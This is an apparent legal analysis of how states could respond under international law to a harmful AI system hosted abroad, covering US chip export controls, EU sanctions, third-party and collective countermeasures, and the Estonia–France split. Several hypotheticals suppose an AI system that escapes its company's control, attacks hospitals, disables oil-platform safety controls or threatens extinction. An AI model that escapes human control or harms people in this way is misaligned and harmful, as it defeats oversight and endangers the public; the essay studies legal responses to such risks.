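The most important restrictions on AI trade are American controls on advanced chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, has changed course several times in two years. In January 2025 its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) expanded the chip controls and added one on the model weights of certain advanced AI systems, but the Trump administration never enforced the framework. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased exports of certain chips to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, though the most advanced chips are still banned.

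BIS's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of buying them. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license or risk losing future supplies. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high, though American-owned buyers are exempt if the sellers file reports. The rule also formally repeals the 2025 framework.

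The Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority under American law (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS gives national security and foreign policy as its reasons, including the danger that AI trained on these chips could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. None of this depends on a wrongful act by China or by the countries where the data centers are. The Netherlands likewise cited public security when it restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023. In December 2022, China complained to the WTO about earlier American controls, and the United States replied that the WTO could not review matters of national security. No panel has ruled on the dispute.

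BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Unlike the toleration of an attack that V complains of, tolerating evasion is not by itself a wrongful act, because a country has no general duty under international law to enforce American export rules. If the United States restricted imports from Malaysia on this ground, it could not call the restriction a countermeasure, so it would need a trade exception. Malaysia has said that it will not let itself be used to get around the controls and is investigating whether chips have left the country, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026).

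V can restrict chip exports without accusing any state of a breach, but only if it is one of the few states that produce the chips, their designs or the machines used to make them.

### The European Union's two instruments

The European Union can respond to cyberattacks with sanctions and to economic pressure with its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Only the latter claims to authorize countermeasures.

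The EU's cyber sanctions, created in 2019, allow it to freeze the assets of people and organizations responsible for serious cyberattacks and ban those people from traveling to its territory. In its position reproduced by CCDCOE, Estonia lists these sanctions as an example of retorsion. Under the EU's legislation, listing someone does not attribute the attack to a state, so the EU does not have to prove that a state committed a breach. But the first list, in July 2020, included a unit of Russian military intelligence. Freezing the property of a state organ may raise the same question of immunity as freezing central bank reserves, whatever the EU calls the measure.

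If people at the company in H had deliberately used the AI system to attack hospitals in an EU country, the EU could put them on the list. An attack by a system that had escaped the company's control would be harder to deal with, because the EU would need to name a person or organization responsible for it.

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), applies when a foreign state uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to pressure the EU or a member country into a particular choice (European Parliament, *Economic coercion by third countries*). The EU has to try dialogue first. As a last resort, it can impose higher duties, restrict trade in services, or limit access to investment and public contracts, according to IEU Monitoring (2023). The preamble, as reproduced by EU Monitor, treats the Articles on State Responsibility as reflecting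 customary law that binds both the EU and other countries.

The EU can justify extra duties as countermeasures only if the country it accuses of coercion has broken international law. The 1986 Nicaragua judgment did not treat even a full trade embargo as unlawful intervention, so the EU could find that a country was coercing it when that country had broken no rule.

An AI attack on hospitals is not economic coercion in this sense. The instrument would fit if H tried to make an EU country drop a safety law by threatening to cut off AI services that the country's companies depend on. Even then it would be slow, since the European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case and member governments in the Council need about eight more weeks to decide. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* observes that hesitant governments can block the instrument at this stage, because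 even recognizing that coercion is happening takes a majority in the Council. The paper proposes letting the Commission make that finding while governments keep control of the response. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, also consider the real constraint political.

### How these measures compare with a cyber operation

| Response | Speed | Reversibility | Legal risk | Effect on a running AI system |
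|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation against the data center | Minutes if V already has access, otherwise weeks or more | Good for a block, poor for deletion or damage | High | Can stop it, unless copies run elsewhere |
| Cutting off cloud servers in V | Minutes to hours | Good | Low | Stops only what runs in V |
| Refusing or revoking chip exports | Days to decide, months to have an effect | Good, though H may switch suppliers | Low to moderate | None at first |
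| Freezing assets | Hours to days | Good if V returns the money | Moderate, and higher for state assets | None, unless H or the company gives in |
| Tariffs or closed airspace | Days to months | V can lift them quickly, but lost trade may not return | Moderate | None, unless H gives in |

Measures outside cyberspace are safer mainly because V can take them on its own territory. If V has misjudged H, it can release the money or reopen its airspace, and it will not have broken into anyone's computers. But only the measures in the first two rows could stop the system without H's cooperation, and the second helps only if the system depends on servers in V.

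If V refuses to sell a company more chips, the company can still run its model on the chips it already has. The Associated Press reports that bills in the US Congress would have the Commerce Department track exported chips, but tracking would not switch them off. Refusing to sell chips would do more against a company that needs new hardware to train a larger model.

V would therefore do best to combine them. In the first hours, it could cut off whatever the attackers use in V and ask H to disconnect the rest. If H refused, V could freeze assets or suspend trade concessions while it decided whether the harm justified a cyber operation.

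### Sanctions and the people of H

Critics of broad sanctions argue that they punish ordinary people for a decision their government took, and that leaders can usually protect themselves from shortages. A trade embargo on H could prevent a nurse there from buying medicine, even though the nurse has no influence over the AI company or the regulator that ignored it. The best-known example is Iraq, where ordinary people suffered severe shortages after the UN imposed a near-total embargo in 1990, while Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the invasion of 2003.

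The usual reply is that governments have learned to target sanctions more narrowly, by freezing the accounts of named officials and companies and exempting food, medicine and aid. In 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. A defender of sanctions could add that V's patients have no say over the AI system either, and that doing nothing leaves them to suffer all of the harm.

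This is a good defense of targeted measures but a weak defense of a general embargo. Even targeted measures have limits, since banks trying to avoid trouble often refuse lawful payments to a country under sanctions. Chip controls can also slow medical research in H along with the AI company's work. The American rule of November 2026 exempts systems that recommend products or posts, but BIS justifies the exemption by their lower security risk, not by concern for the public.

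The law protects people in H unevenly. If V's embargo breaches a trade agreement, it has to be a proportionate countermeasure, and a tribunal can weigh the suffering it causes. If V has no trade agreement with H, the same embargo is retorsion and may not have to be proportionate. Human rights treaties partly fill this gap. The UN committee on economic and social rights said in 1997 that sanctions must take full account of those rights "whatever the circumstances", and both main UN human rights covenants forbid depriving a people of its means of subsistence. An embargo that cut off H's food supply could therefore be unlawful even if V had never promised to trade with H.

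## Obligations owed to all states and Article 54

V's asset freeze or embargo would put more pressure on H if other states joined in. F, V's ally, is free to use retorsion. But if F has promised H landing rights in a treaty, closing its airports to H's airlines would breach the treaty, and Article 49 allows only the injured state to take countermeasures. F has not been attacked, so its best argument would be that H broke an obligation it owed to every state, including F.

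### From Barcelona Traction to Article 48

Most international obligations run between two states. If H breaks a fishing agreement with V, F has no say. The International Court of Justice described an exception in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), in which Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in an electricity company that operated in Spain but was registered in Canada. Belgium lost because only Canada could claim for the company. In passing, the Court observed that a state owes some obligations to the international community as a whole, and that every state has a legal interest in them because the rights involved are so important. Lawyers call these obligations erga omnes, Latin for "toward all". The Court's examples were the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. A treaty can also create obligations erga omnes partes, which each party owes to all the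 other parties.

*Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, Asada's 2025 proposal to the International Law Commission, traces how courts have developed the concept of obligations owed to all states. Courts have added the prohibition of torture and the right of peoples to self-determination to the list, but there is no agreed test for what else belongs on it. The International Court of Justice also took four decades to rule in favor of an uninjured state on this basis. In 2012 it held that Belgium could require Senegal to investigate the former president of Chad for torture and either prosecute or extradite him, because both states were parties to the Convention against Torture. In 2022 it let The Gambia sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya.

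If H breaches such an obligation, Article 48 lets F demand that H stop, give assurances against repetition, and make reparation to V or the other victims. According to Asada, the Commission conceded that the demand for reparation on someone else's behalf was partly new law. F also needs a court with jurisdiction if it wants a judgment. In 1995 the International Court of Justice refused to decide Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor, although the case involved self-determination, because it would have had to judge Indonesia's conduct without Indonesia's consent.

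### The 2000 draft and its critics

H may ignore F's demand. Draft Article 54 in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2000) would have allowed any state, including F, to take countermeasures for the benefit of the victims of a serious breach. A breach was serious if it was a gross or systematic failure to meet an obligation that protected fundamental interests of the international community, and if it risked substantial harm to those interests. States taking countermeasures at the same time had to cooperate to keep them within the usual limits. A countermeasure that a non-injured state takes because the obligation was owed to it too is called a third-party countermeasure.

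*Third-party countermeasures*, a 2015 chapter by Martin Dawidowicz, an international lawyer who defends such measures, recounts the debate. James Crawford, who led the drafting, admitted that existing law did not clearly support the proposal. He feared that states with no peaceful means of enforcing fundamental rules would intervene in worse ways. Bruno Simma, then a member of the Commission, was thinking of the 1999 Kosovo war, in which NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorization.

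Many governments were unconvinced by the article. China thought it would provide a pretext for power politics, and Cuba, Mexico, Japan and Israel also wanted the Commission to delete it. Botswana expected powerful states to use it against weaker ones they disliked for other reasons. Russia objected that large powers would play "international policemen", though it seemed willing to make an exception for the gravest breaches. Cameroon worried that states would bypass the Security Council. Ian Brownlie, a British member of the Commission, called the proposal "lex horrenda", or horrifying law. However, Spain considered the article correct, Italy wanted it to go further, and Chile and Costa Rica accepted the principle.

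Scholars disagree about whether more governments supported or opposed the draft. Christian Tams counts more governments that accepted it, expressly or by implication, than opposed it. Alexandra Hofer reviewed the same statements in a 2025 article on third-party countermeasures and found that most governments either opposed the draft or feared abuse. The totals depend on how one counts governments that liked the idea but wanted more safeguards. More importantly, even supportive governments did not treat the rule as existing law. The Netherlands called it innovative, Jordan called it new, and Argentina regarded it as progressive development.

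### What "lawful measures" means

Britain suggested replacing the article with a saving clause that left the question open. Under the final Article 54, the chapter on countermeasures "does not prejudice the right" of a state entitled to invoke responsibility under Article 48 "to take lawful measures" to end the breach and obtain reparation.

One reading limits these words to measures that are lawful anyway, such as retorsion or the use of a treaty exception. The drafters deleted the word "countermeasures" from the text and left Article 49 referring only to an injured state. On this reading, F may stop voluntary aid to H but may not break the aviation treaty.

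The other reading is that a third-party countermeasure is itself a "lawful measure" if customary law permits it. The chapter never restricted retorsion, so a clause that protected only retorsion would be redundant. This argument is sound, but it does not give F a right to take countermeasures. It only means that the Articles do not bar such a right if F can find one in custom. The Commission's explanation is consistent with this, since it wrote that there was "no clearly recognized entitlement" to such countermeasures in 2001 and left the matter to later development. Whether F has the right therefore depends on what states have done and what they believed the law allowed.

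### The practice since then

Dawidowicz argues that the Commission overlooked much of the state practice. His best example is Syria. After the government began shooting protesters in 2011, the Arab League suspended Syria's membership, and many states froze the assets of President Bashar al-Assad and the central bank. In September 2012 sixty members of a sanctions working group welcomed the pressure and urged other countries to do the same. Both Western and non-Western states took part.

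The table lists the most frequently discussed examples. In each case, states were responding to violence or repression that they regarded as a breach of fundamental rules.

| Target | Measure that may have needed an excuse | Why it is a doubtful precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, from 2003 | The United States banned imports, although both states belonged to the WTO | The United States could have relied on a security exception |
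| Libya, 2011 | Switzerland and the United States froze assets of the leadership or the state | The Security Council ordered asset freezes of its own within days |
| Syria, from 2011 | Many states froze assets of the president and the central bank | They did not call the freezes countermeasures |
| Belarus, 2021 | The EU closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines after Belarus forced down a passenger plane | The plane was flying between two EU capitals, so some EU states could claim to be injured |
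| Russia, from 2014 | The EU cut Russian state-owned companies off from its capital markets | The EU's court held in 2017 that a security exception covered the measures |
| Russia, from 2022 | Many states froze central bank reserves and closed their airspace | The legal basis remains in dispute |

Dawidowicz acknowledges that governments rarely use the term "countermeasures". He argues that they have still relied on the idea in substance, because they broke obligations to enforce fundamental rules and had no other justification available. He infers their opinio juris from this conduct.

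Hofer replies that the states imposing sanctions often did have another justification. When Iran sued the United States over US sanctions, the United States pointed to a security exception in the treaty between them. The EU says its sanctions comply fully with international law, which could mean it considers them retorsion, excusable countermeasures or a mix of both. American officials describe sanctions as a sovereign right and a tool of foreign policy. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice declined to find a new right of intervention partly because the United States had defended its conduct with statements of policy, not of law.

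In 2000 the United States and Britain argued against draft Article 54 when they could easily have endorsed it. Both were among the states that had most often taken the kind of measures it would have covered. Tanzania also opposed it, after taking such measures against apartheid South Africa and later Burundi. Dawidowicz attributes this to the mix of law and politics in this area. Hofer thinks these governments may have been deliberately withholding their consent to a rule that others could use against them, which seems the more natural explanation.

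Hofer has the better argument on custom. A practice that may be retorsion, a treaty exception or a countermeasure cannot show by itself that states accept third-party countermeasures. Dawidowicz is more persuasive on the supposed conflict with the UN Charter. The Security Council's job is to keep the peace, which is not the same as enforcing the law, and states have taken such measures against Argentina, Iraq and Sudan while the Council was dealing with the same crises.

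The law may be moving toward permitting third-party countermeasures. In April 2024, the Dutch government announced that it considers countermeasures in the general interest permissible after serious breaches of fundamental rules. Dias sees growing support since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but still finds the evidence insufficient. Asada advises the International Law Commission to leave third-party countermeasures out of any new project on obligations erga omnes, because the practice is controversial and the question has become political.

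The best-known attempt to state a rule is the Institute of International Law's *Obligations Erga Omnes in International Law* (2005). The Institute is a private association of scholars, so its resolutions are evidence of expert opinion and do not bind states. The 2005 resolution would allow all states to take non-forcible countermeasures after a "widely acknowledged grave breach", on conditions similar to those for the injured state. The requirement of wide acknowledgment is meant to prevent a state from acting on an accusation that only it believes. Dawidowicz does not think the law contains this requirement. He finds that states usually issue joint statements before they act, but for practical reasons and not because they feel obliged to.

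### The frozen Russian reserves

The freeze on Russian central bank assets is the hardest case to explain as ordinary foreign policy, because state property enjoys immunity and the sums are large. The G7 countries and their partners immobilized roughly $300 billion after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, most of it held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. Even for this measure, Hofer finds no language of third-party countermeasures in the G7's statements, at least up to early 2025.

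Unusually, the United States claimed to be an injured state itself, on the ground that it was an ally that had financed Ukraine's economy and defense. If that were enough, almost any state could become an injured state by sending money to the victim, and the distinction in Article 49 would mean very little.

Governments were more careful about taking the money than about freezing it. In May 2024 the EU decided to use only the profits from the frozen assets, and in June the G7 agreed to raise about $50 billion for Ukraine against those profits. China, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia reportedly urged the EU not to confiscate the assets themselves. Some scholars would go further. Menno Kamminga argues that confiscation could be a permissible third-party countermeasure, and points to a Canadian law that allows the government to confiscate a foreign state's property after a grave breach of international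 law. Ingrid Brunk, by contrast, argues that governments badly want the money but have not taken it because they believe the law forbids it.

Brunk's inference from restraint has the same weakness as Dawidowicz's inference from action, because a government's reasons for either are hard to determine. A government may hold back because it fears a lawsuit, a run on the euro or Russian retaliation against its companies. Russian courts did order the seizure of hundreds of millions of euros belonging to European banks in May 2024.

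In December 2025 the EU used a power in its treaties for economic emergencies to make the immobilization indefinite, so it no longer had to renew the freeze by unanimous vote every six months. Its leaders could not agree on a plan to lend the frozen money to Ukraine, and decided instead that the EU would borrow €90 billion on the markets. A state cannot excuse a breach of international law by citing its own rules, so making the freeze indefinite did not settle whether an uninjured state may freeze another's reserves.

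### Whether H has breached an obligation of this kind

Even if third-party countermeasures are lawful, F would have to show that H breached an obligation owed to all states, and the breach that V is most likely to prove does not qualify. If H knew of the attack on V's hospitals and did nothing, it breached its duty of due diligence toward V, but that breach does not obviously wrong F.

Aggression would breach an obligation owed to all states, but it means the use of armed force by a state, so neither a private company's AI system nor a government that regulates the company badly commits it. The argument becomes plausible only if H's own forces use the system to cause destruction comparable to a military attack. In that case F would hardly need Article 54, because it could help V in collective self-defense if V asked.

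Basic human rights are a more promising ground. The Court mentioned them in 1970, and the Institute's resolution lists them. If H's government used an AI system to select members of an ethnic group for killing, every state could invoke H's responsibility. The attack on V's hospitals is harder to bring under this ground. H at most failed to protect V's patients, and governments and courts disagree about whether a state's human rights duties reach people in another country. The 2000 draft also required a gross or systematic failure, and one attack that a regulator mishandled would probably not qualify. The case would be stronger if H had ignored a long series of lethal attacks from its territory.

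The shared environment has become a stronger candidate for obligations owed to all states since the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change of July 23, 2025. The Court held that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from causing significant harm to the climate system, and that they owe this duty to all. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court reasoned that all states share an interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". Any state, even an uninjured one, may therefore invoke the responsibility of a state that breaches the duty. An uninjured state can demand an end to the breach and guarantees against repetition but no reparation for itself, as Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* explains.

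Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* describes the Court's finding as one about protecting the climate system and other parts of the environment from greenhouse gas emissions. The Court did not hold that every duty to prevent cross-border harm is owed to all states. A post from the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore notes that the Court dealt with the matter in "five terse paragraphs", which leaves little reasoning to extend to other fields. The right to invoke responsibility under Article 48 is also not a right to take countermeasures.

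The result is slightly absurd for H because, if its data center runs on gas turbines, their emissions are closer to what the Court had in mind than anything the AI system does to hospitals. The environmental argument does not cover attacks on computers, but it could work for an AI system that disabled the safety controls of oil platforms and polluted the high seas, or perhaps for one that helped someone release an organism that spread through wild species.

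A future AI treaty could remove most of these difficulties by making its safety rules obligations erga omnes partes. It might even make Article 54 unnecessary, because under Article 42 every party counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission's standard example is disarmament. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models could work the same way, because each party accepts the cap on the understanding that the rest will too. If H secretly trained a larger model, F could then take countermeasures as an injured state. But the treaty would bind only its parties, and H could decline to join.

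### The argument from a risk to everyone

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They treat this as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, but think the size of the possible loss makes up for that uncertainty.

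Their article is about whether the duty exists, and the case for owing it to all states builds on that. No single state would have a special right to complain about an AI system that escaped human control and threatened everyone. If only an injured state could invoke the duty, there might be no state left to do so once the harm occurred. The Court has recognized a common danger before, calling climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions" in a passage that opens A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*. If a state owes all others a duty to restrain emissions that do their damage over decades, it would be odd if it owed them no duty to stop a company from building something that could kill everyone much sooner.

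A duty to regulate would also let other states respond before any harm occurred, because H would breach the duty as soon as it failed to regulate.

The strongest reply is that "erga omnes" describes whom a state owes an obligation to, and cannot create the obligation. However grave the danger, someone has to show that states have accepted a rule against it. The climate opinion rested on treaties that nearly every state had joined and on decades of environmental law, and there is no comparable body of law for AI. Druzin and colleagues say that no legal framework for the extinction risk exists, and that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention addresses it directly.

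The history of nuclear weapons strongly supports this reply. In 1996 the International Court of Justice acknowledged that these weapons could destroy all civilization and the planet's entire ecosystem, but it found no comprehensive and universal ban on them in either custom or treaty law. If a danger to all humanity were enough to create a rule, the Court would have found one then. States could still develop a duty to control dangerous AI systems, and the common risk is a good reason to do so. Until they do, F cannot take countermeasures against H for breaching such a duty.

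### Self-appointed enforcers

Small states have a further reason for caution. In 1850 Britain blockaded the port of Piraeus because Greece would not compensate a British subject for a mob attack. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, defended the blockade by comparing British subjects to the citizens of ancient Rome. Dawidowicz suggests that states would now make this kind of claim on behalf of humanity. Governments that remember being coerced in this way do not find the new justification much more reassuring.

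The worry about abuse is greater for AI than for atrocities because the states best able to cut off chips, freeze reserves or break into a data center also have the largest AI industries. If every state could enforce a duty not to host excessively dangerous AI, a leading AI power could sabotage a rival's project and claim to be protecting humanity. Modest sanctions from dozens of states could also add up to a response far out of proportion to the breach, which is why the 2000 draft required states to coordinate.

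Dawidowicz replies that the feared abuse has mostly not occurred. States have generally acted against breaches that were widely acknowledged, and Simma complained that they did too little about human rights violations. This reply is fair for Syria, where several international bodies had condemned the killings, but it is much less reassuring for AI, because a claim that a model is too dangerous may rest on secret test results or on a forecast that other experts reject.

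The Institute's requirement of wide acknowledgment would be most valuable here, whether or not it is already law. If F had to wait until, say, a large majority of the General Assembly had found H in serious breach, it could not act on its own intelligence reports or for the benefit of its own AI companies. Waiting would also make F less likely to have to compensate H for a mistake.

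## Helping an injured state on request and the split between Estonia and France

F has another argument, which does not depend on what kind of obligation H breached. Suppose V has nobody who can reach the AI system in H's data center, and it asks F, which has a large cyber agency, for help. F could then claim to be acting on V's behalf and exercising V's right to take countermeasures. Lawyers who work on cyber operations usually call this a collective countermeasure. F would not have to show that H owed it anything, but it would have to show that V's request can give it a right it otherwise lacks.

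### The Nicaragua judgment

The International Court of Justice came closest to this question in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had supported the contras, mined Nicaraguan harbors and attacked oil installations. It said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, because Nicaragua was supporting armed groups there. The Court rejected this claim of collective self-defense, partly because none of the three had asked for American help when the operations began.

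The Court then considered whether the United States could justify its acts as countermeasures to wrongs by Nicaragua against its neighbors that fell short of an armed attack. It held in paragraph 249 that, even if all the accusations were true, only the victims could have taken proportionate countermeasures. Nicaragua's alleged acts "could not justify counter-measures taken by a third State, the United States".

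Delerue sees two limits to the judgment as a precedent. The American operations involved force, which is never allowed in a countermeasure, and no victim had requested them. James Crawford thought the Court might have decided differently if a victim had made a request. The missing request is the better reason for caution, because the Court's reasoning seems to cover peaceful measures too. The Court first ruled out countermeasures by a third state and only then added that intervention by force was particularly unjustified. But it never had to decide what difference a request would make. The judgment therefore counts against F, though H could not call it conclusive.

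### What Estonia and France said

Estonia had a practical reason to raise the question of helping an injured state. Between April 27 and May 18, 2007, floods of traffic overwhelmed Estonian government, bank and media websites, and Estonia blamed Russia. Some lawyers discussed whether NATO could respond in collective self-defense, but Delerue doubts that the traffic amounted to an armed attack. If it did not, Estonia's allies could protest or expel diplomats, but they had no clear right to disable the computers behind the traffic.

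President Kersti Kaljulaid addressed this gap on May 29, 2019, when she opened the CCDCOE's annual conference in Tallinn. She said Estonia was "furthering the position" that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the injured state, provided the measures are proportionate and follow the other customary rules. She argued that states had long acted together to stop violations, and that they should be able to do so when diplomacy fails and the law does not permit force. She did not say that the injured state must ask for help first, although most later discussion assumes it must.

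France's Ministry of the Armed Forces took the opposite position that September. It wrote that France may take countermeasures only as the victim and that "collective counter-measures are not authorised", so France could not use them to respond to a violation of another state's rights. France repeated this position in a paper it sent to the United Nations in December 2021.

Many writers describe the two positions of 2019 as contradictory. Just Security's *Estonia Speaks Out on Key Rules for Cyberspace* (2019), published the week after the speech, interpreted Kaljulaid as asserting an existing right. Delerue thinks she was asking for the law to change. On his reading, Estonia and France largely agreed in 2019 about what the law allowed but differed over what it should allow. Kaljulaid spoke of "furthering" a position, which sounds more like promoting a new rule than reporting an old one.

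Estonia went further in July 2021, when its statement for a UN compendium listed retorsion, countermeasures and self-defense as responses that "can be either individual or collective". Allies are already allowed to practice retorsion and self-defense together, so Estonia evidently considered collective countermeasures lawful too. The disagreement about existing law dates from that statement, and France confirmed its own view five months later.

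It is less clear whether France also rejects third-party countermeasures. In *The Countermeasures of Others*, Jackson and Paddeu count France among the states that do, whereas Delerue thinks it addressed only collective ones. The French text allows either reading. France says it must be the victim, which would exclude both kinds, but it rules out countermeasures where another state's rights are infringed. If H breached an obligation owed to every state, France could argue that its own rights were infringed.

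Just Security noted another gap in Estonia's position, since Kaljulaid did not say clearly whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can breach. If it is not, as the United Kingdom holds, most hostile cyber operations are not wrongful acts, so neither the victim nor its allies can take countermeasures in response.

### The eleven states that had spoken by June 2025

The table follows Delerue's classification.

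| State and date | Third-party countermeasures | Collective countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia (2019) | Not addressed | Argued for |
| Estonia (2021) | Not addressed | Permitted |
| France (2019) | Not addressed | Not permitted |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not addressed | Argued for |
| Canada (2022) | Not addressed | Not permitted |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Poland (2022) | Permitted | Not addressed |
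| Denmark (2023) | Argued for | Unclear |
| Ireland (2023) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Austria (2024) | Permitted | Not addressed |
| Colombia (2025) | Permitted | Not addressed |

Only three of the eleven say that a request from V would be enough under existing law, and only Costa Rica says so plainly. It allows other states to take countermeasures when the breached obligation was owed to all or "upon request by the injured State". Estonia's 2021 statement does not mention a request. Ireland endorses "third party or collective countermeasures" in limited circumstances, especially after breaches of peremptory norms. That suggests the third-party kind, but Ireland also explains that these measures matter for states without the technology to respond alone, which suggests the collective kind. Delerue thinks this adds to the confusion.

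The other supporters are more hesitant. New Zealand is "open to the proposition" that victims may ask for help in limited circumstances. The United Kingdom invites states to consider how the law "accommodates, or could accommodate" such requests. Denmark describes a state that suffers a breach of an obligation owed to all and asks others to join its response, but does not make clear whether both the request and a breach of that kind are required. If both are, Denmark would not support F in a case where H had wronged only V.

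Austria uses the term "collective countermeasures" for responses to breaches of obligations owed to all, and it does not insist on a request from the injured state. It also expects cyber activities to breach such obligations only rarely. Its use of the same term as Estonia is therefore not evidence that it supports Estonia's position.

Canada's refusal to endorse collective countermeasures is the most useful for F. Canada found too little state practice and opinio juris to support them, but it accepts that other states may assist an injured state that lacks technical or legal expertise, so long as the injured state alone decides how to respond.

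Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 governments that have published positions, up from 33 in Delerue's survey. Even if every newcomer had sided with Estonia, the supporters would still be a small minority of the UN's 193 members. The eleven supporters also come from a narrow part of the world, with none in the UN's African or Asia-Pacific group and seven in the group of Western European and other states.

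### What statements and silence prove

In its 2018 conclusions on customary law, the International Law Commission called a government's express public statement the clearest evidence of its opinio juris, but it also wrote that a belief without supporting practice is "mere aspiration". No state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure of any kind, so there is hardly any practice to support governments' statements on collective cyber countermeasures.

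The statements also differ in weight. Governments usually issue them as surveys of the whole field, not in a dispute where the answer has consequences. Denmark calls its paper an official position that will guide its responses to unlawful acts, while Switzerland describes its own as "neither exhaustive nor conclusive". Governments wrote many of the statements on request. In December 2018, for example, the General Assembly asked the 25 states in its expert group on cybersecurity for national contributions, and 15 supplied one, seven of them for the first time.

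Kubo Mačák of the University of Exeter, who discussed these documents with representatives of almost 50 countries, argues that they are more than policy because they contain legal reasoning. But he finds their precise legal value uncertain and wants governments to say how much legal weight they intend the documents to have, according to Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*. This would help here because if New Zealand said outright that it was proposing a new rule, nobody could cite its position as evidence that the rule already exists.

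States can do this at the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, which held its first full session in July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that the forum discussed international law on July 22. Mačák also suggests a study by the International Law Commission or an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice.

The United States, Germany and Japan are among the 22 states in Delerue's survey that said nothing about countermeasures by non-injured states. The EU, to which both Estonia and France belong, also left the question out of its common declaration of November 2024. Under the Commission's conclusions, failing to react counts as acceptance only if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Japan is not obliged to respond to a speech in Tallinn, and it cannot respond to an operation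 that is kept secret. Silence therefore doesn't directly help either Estonia or France, but it hurts Estonia more, because the side that claims a permissive exception has to show that states generally accept it.

Older practice outside cyberspace offers little more. Jackson and Paddeu examine two cases that might show states taking countermeasures for another state. In one, the nine members of the European Economic Community agreed in April 1980 on sanctions against Iran over the American hostages, including a ban on new export contracts. It is doubtful that these measures broke any obligation to Iran, and the hostage-taking may in any case have breached obligations owed to every state.

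The other case concerns gold that Germany looted from Rome in 1943 and which turned out to belong to Albania. Albania had not paid the damages it owed Britain for the *Corfu Channel* mines. Britain, France and the United States, which controlled the gold, agreed to give it to Britain unless Italy could prove a better claim. The lawyer Michael Akehurst later called this a clear case of reprisals by third states. Jackson and Paddeu consider the case much narrower, because Britain was enforcing an unpaid judgment and argued that all states had an interest in compliance with the Court's rulings. Britain also looked for Albanian property in its own territory, found none, and never asked its allies to seize any in theirs.

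### Whether allies should be allowed to act

The case for Estonia's rule starts from states' unequal ability to take countermeasures. A state that cannot break into a foreign data center is left with slower measures, such as closing its waters to H's ships. Jackson and Paddeu point out that small economies also hold fewer foreign state assets to freeze. Such a state is harmed by the attack and again by its inability to enforce its rights.

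This is a serious complaint, but V can get some of the help it needs without a new rule by hiring a private company to carry out the operation. The company's conduct would count as V's because it acted on V's instructions, and V's right to take countermeasures would excuse that conduct. Jackson and Paddeu explain that F cannot rely on the same reasoning, because F directly owes H a duty to respect its sovereignty and needs its own excuse for breaching it, while a private company generally has no such duty under international law. V's poverty is a better argument for letting it buy or borrow capabilities than for releasing F from its obligations.

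A right to help would also leave F free to refuse, or to help only when the target was a rival. Jackson and Paddeu quote Martti Koskenniemi's warning that powerful states could build an order to their liking by choosing which violations to enforce. A leading AI power, for instance, might agree to disable a rival's data center at V's request but refuse to disable one owned by its own company.

The other main argument for collective countermeasures is an analogy with collective self-defense. If F may send aircraft to defend V against an armed attack, it seems strange that F may not switch off a server to protect V from a lesser wrong. Delerue notes the risk that victims will describe a cyber operation as an armed attack because that is the only way to bring in their allies, which would make a wider conflict more likely.

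The parallel fails as a reading of existing law. All states have an interest in the ban on force, so F already has a legal stake when someone attacks V. On Jackson and Paddeu's account, V's request limits how F may act on that stake rather than creating it. The International Law Commission used requests the same way in its 2000 draft on third-party countermeasures, which required other states to wait for one if there was an identifiable victim. Article 51 of the UN Charter also expressly provides for collective self-defense, while no treaty of similar reach provides for collective countermeasures. The parallel is more persuasive as a reason to change the law, since a rule that gives V more help against missiles than against malware leaves it exposed.

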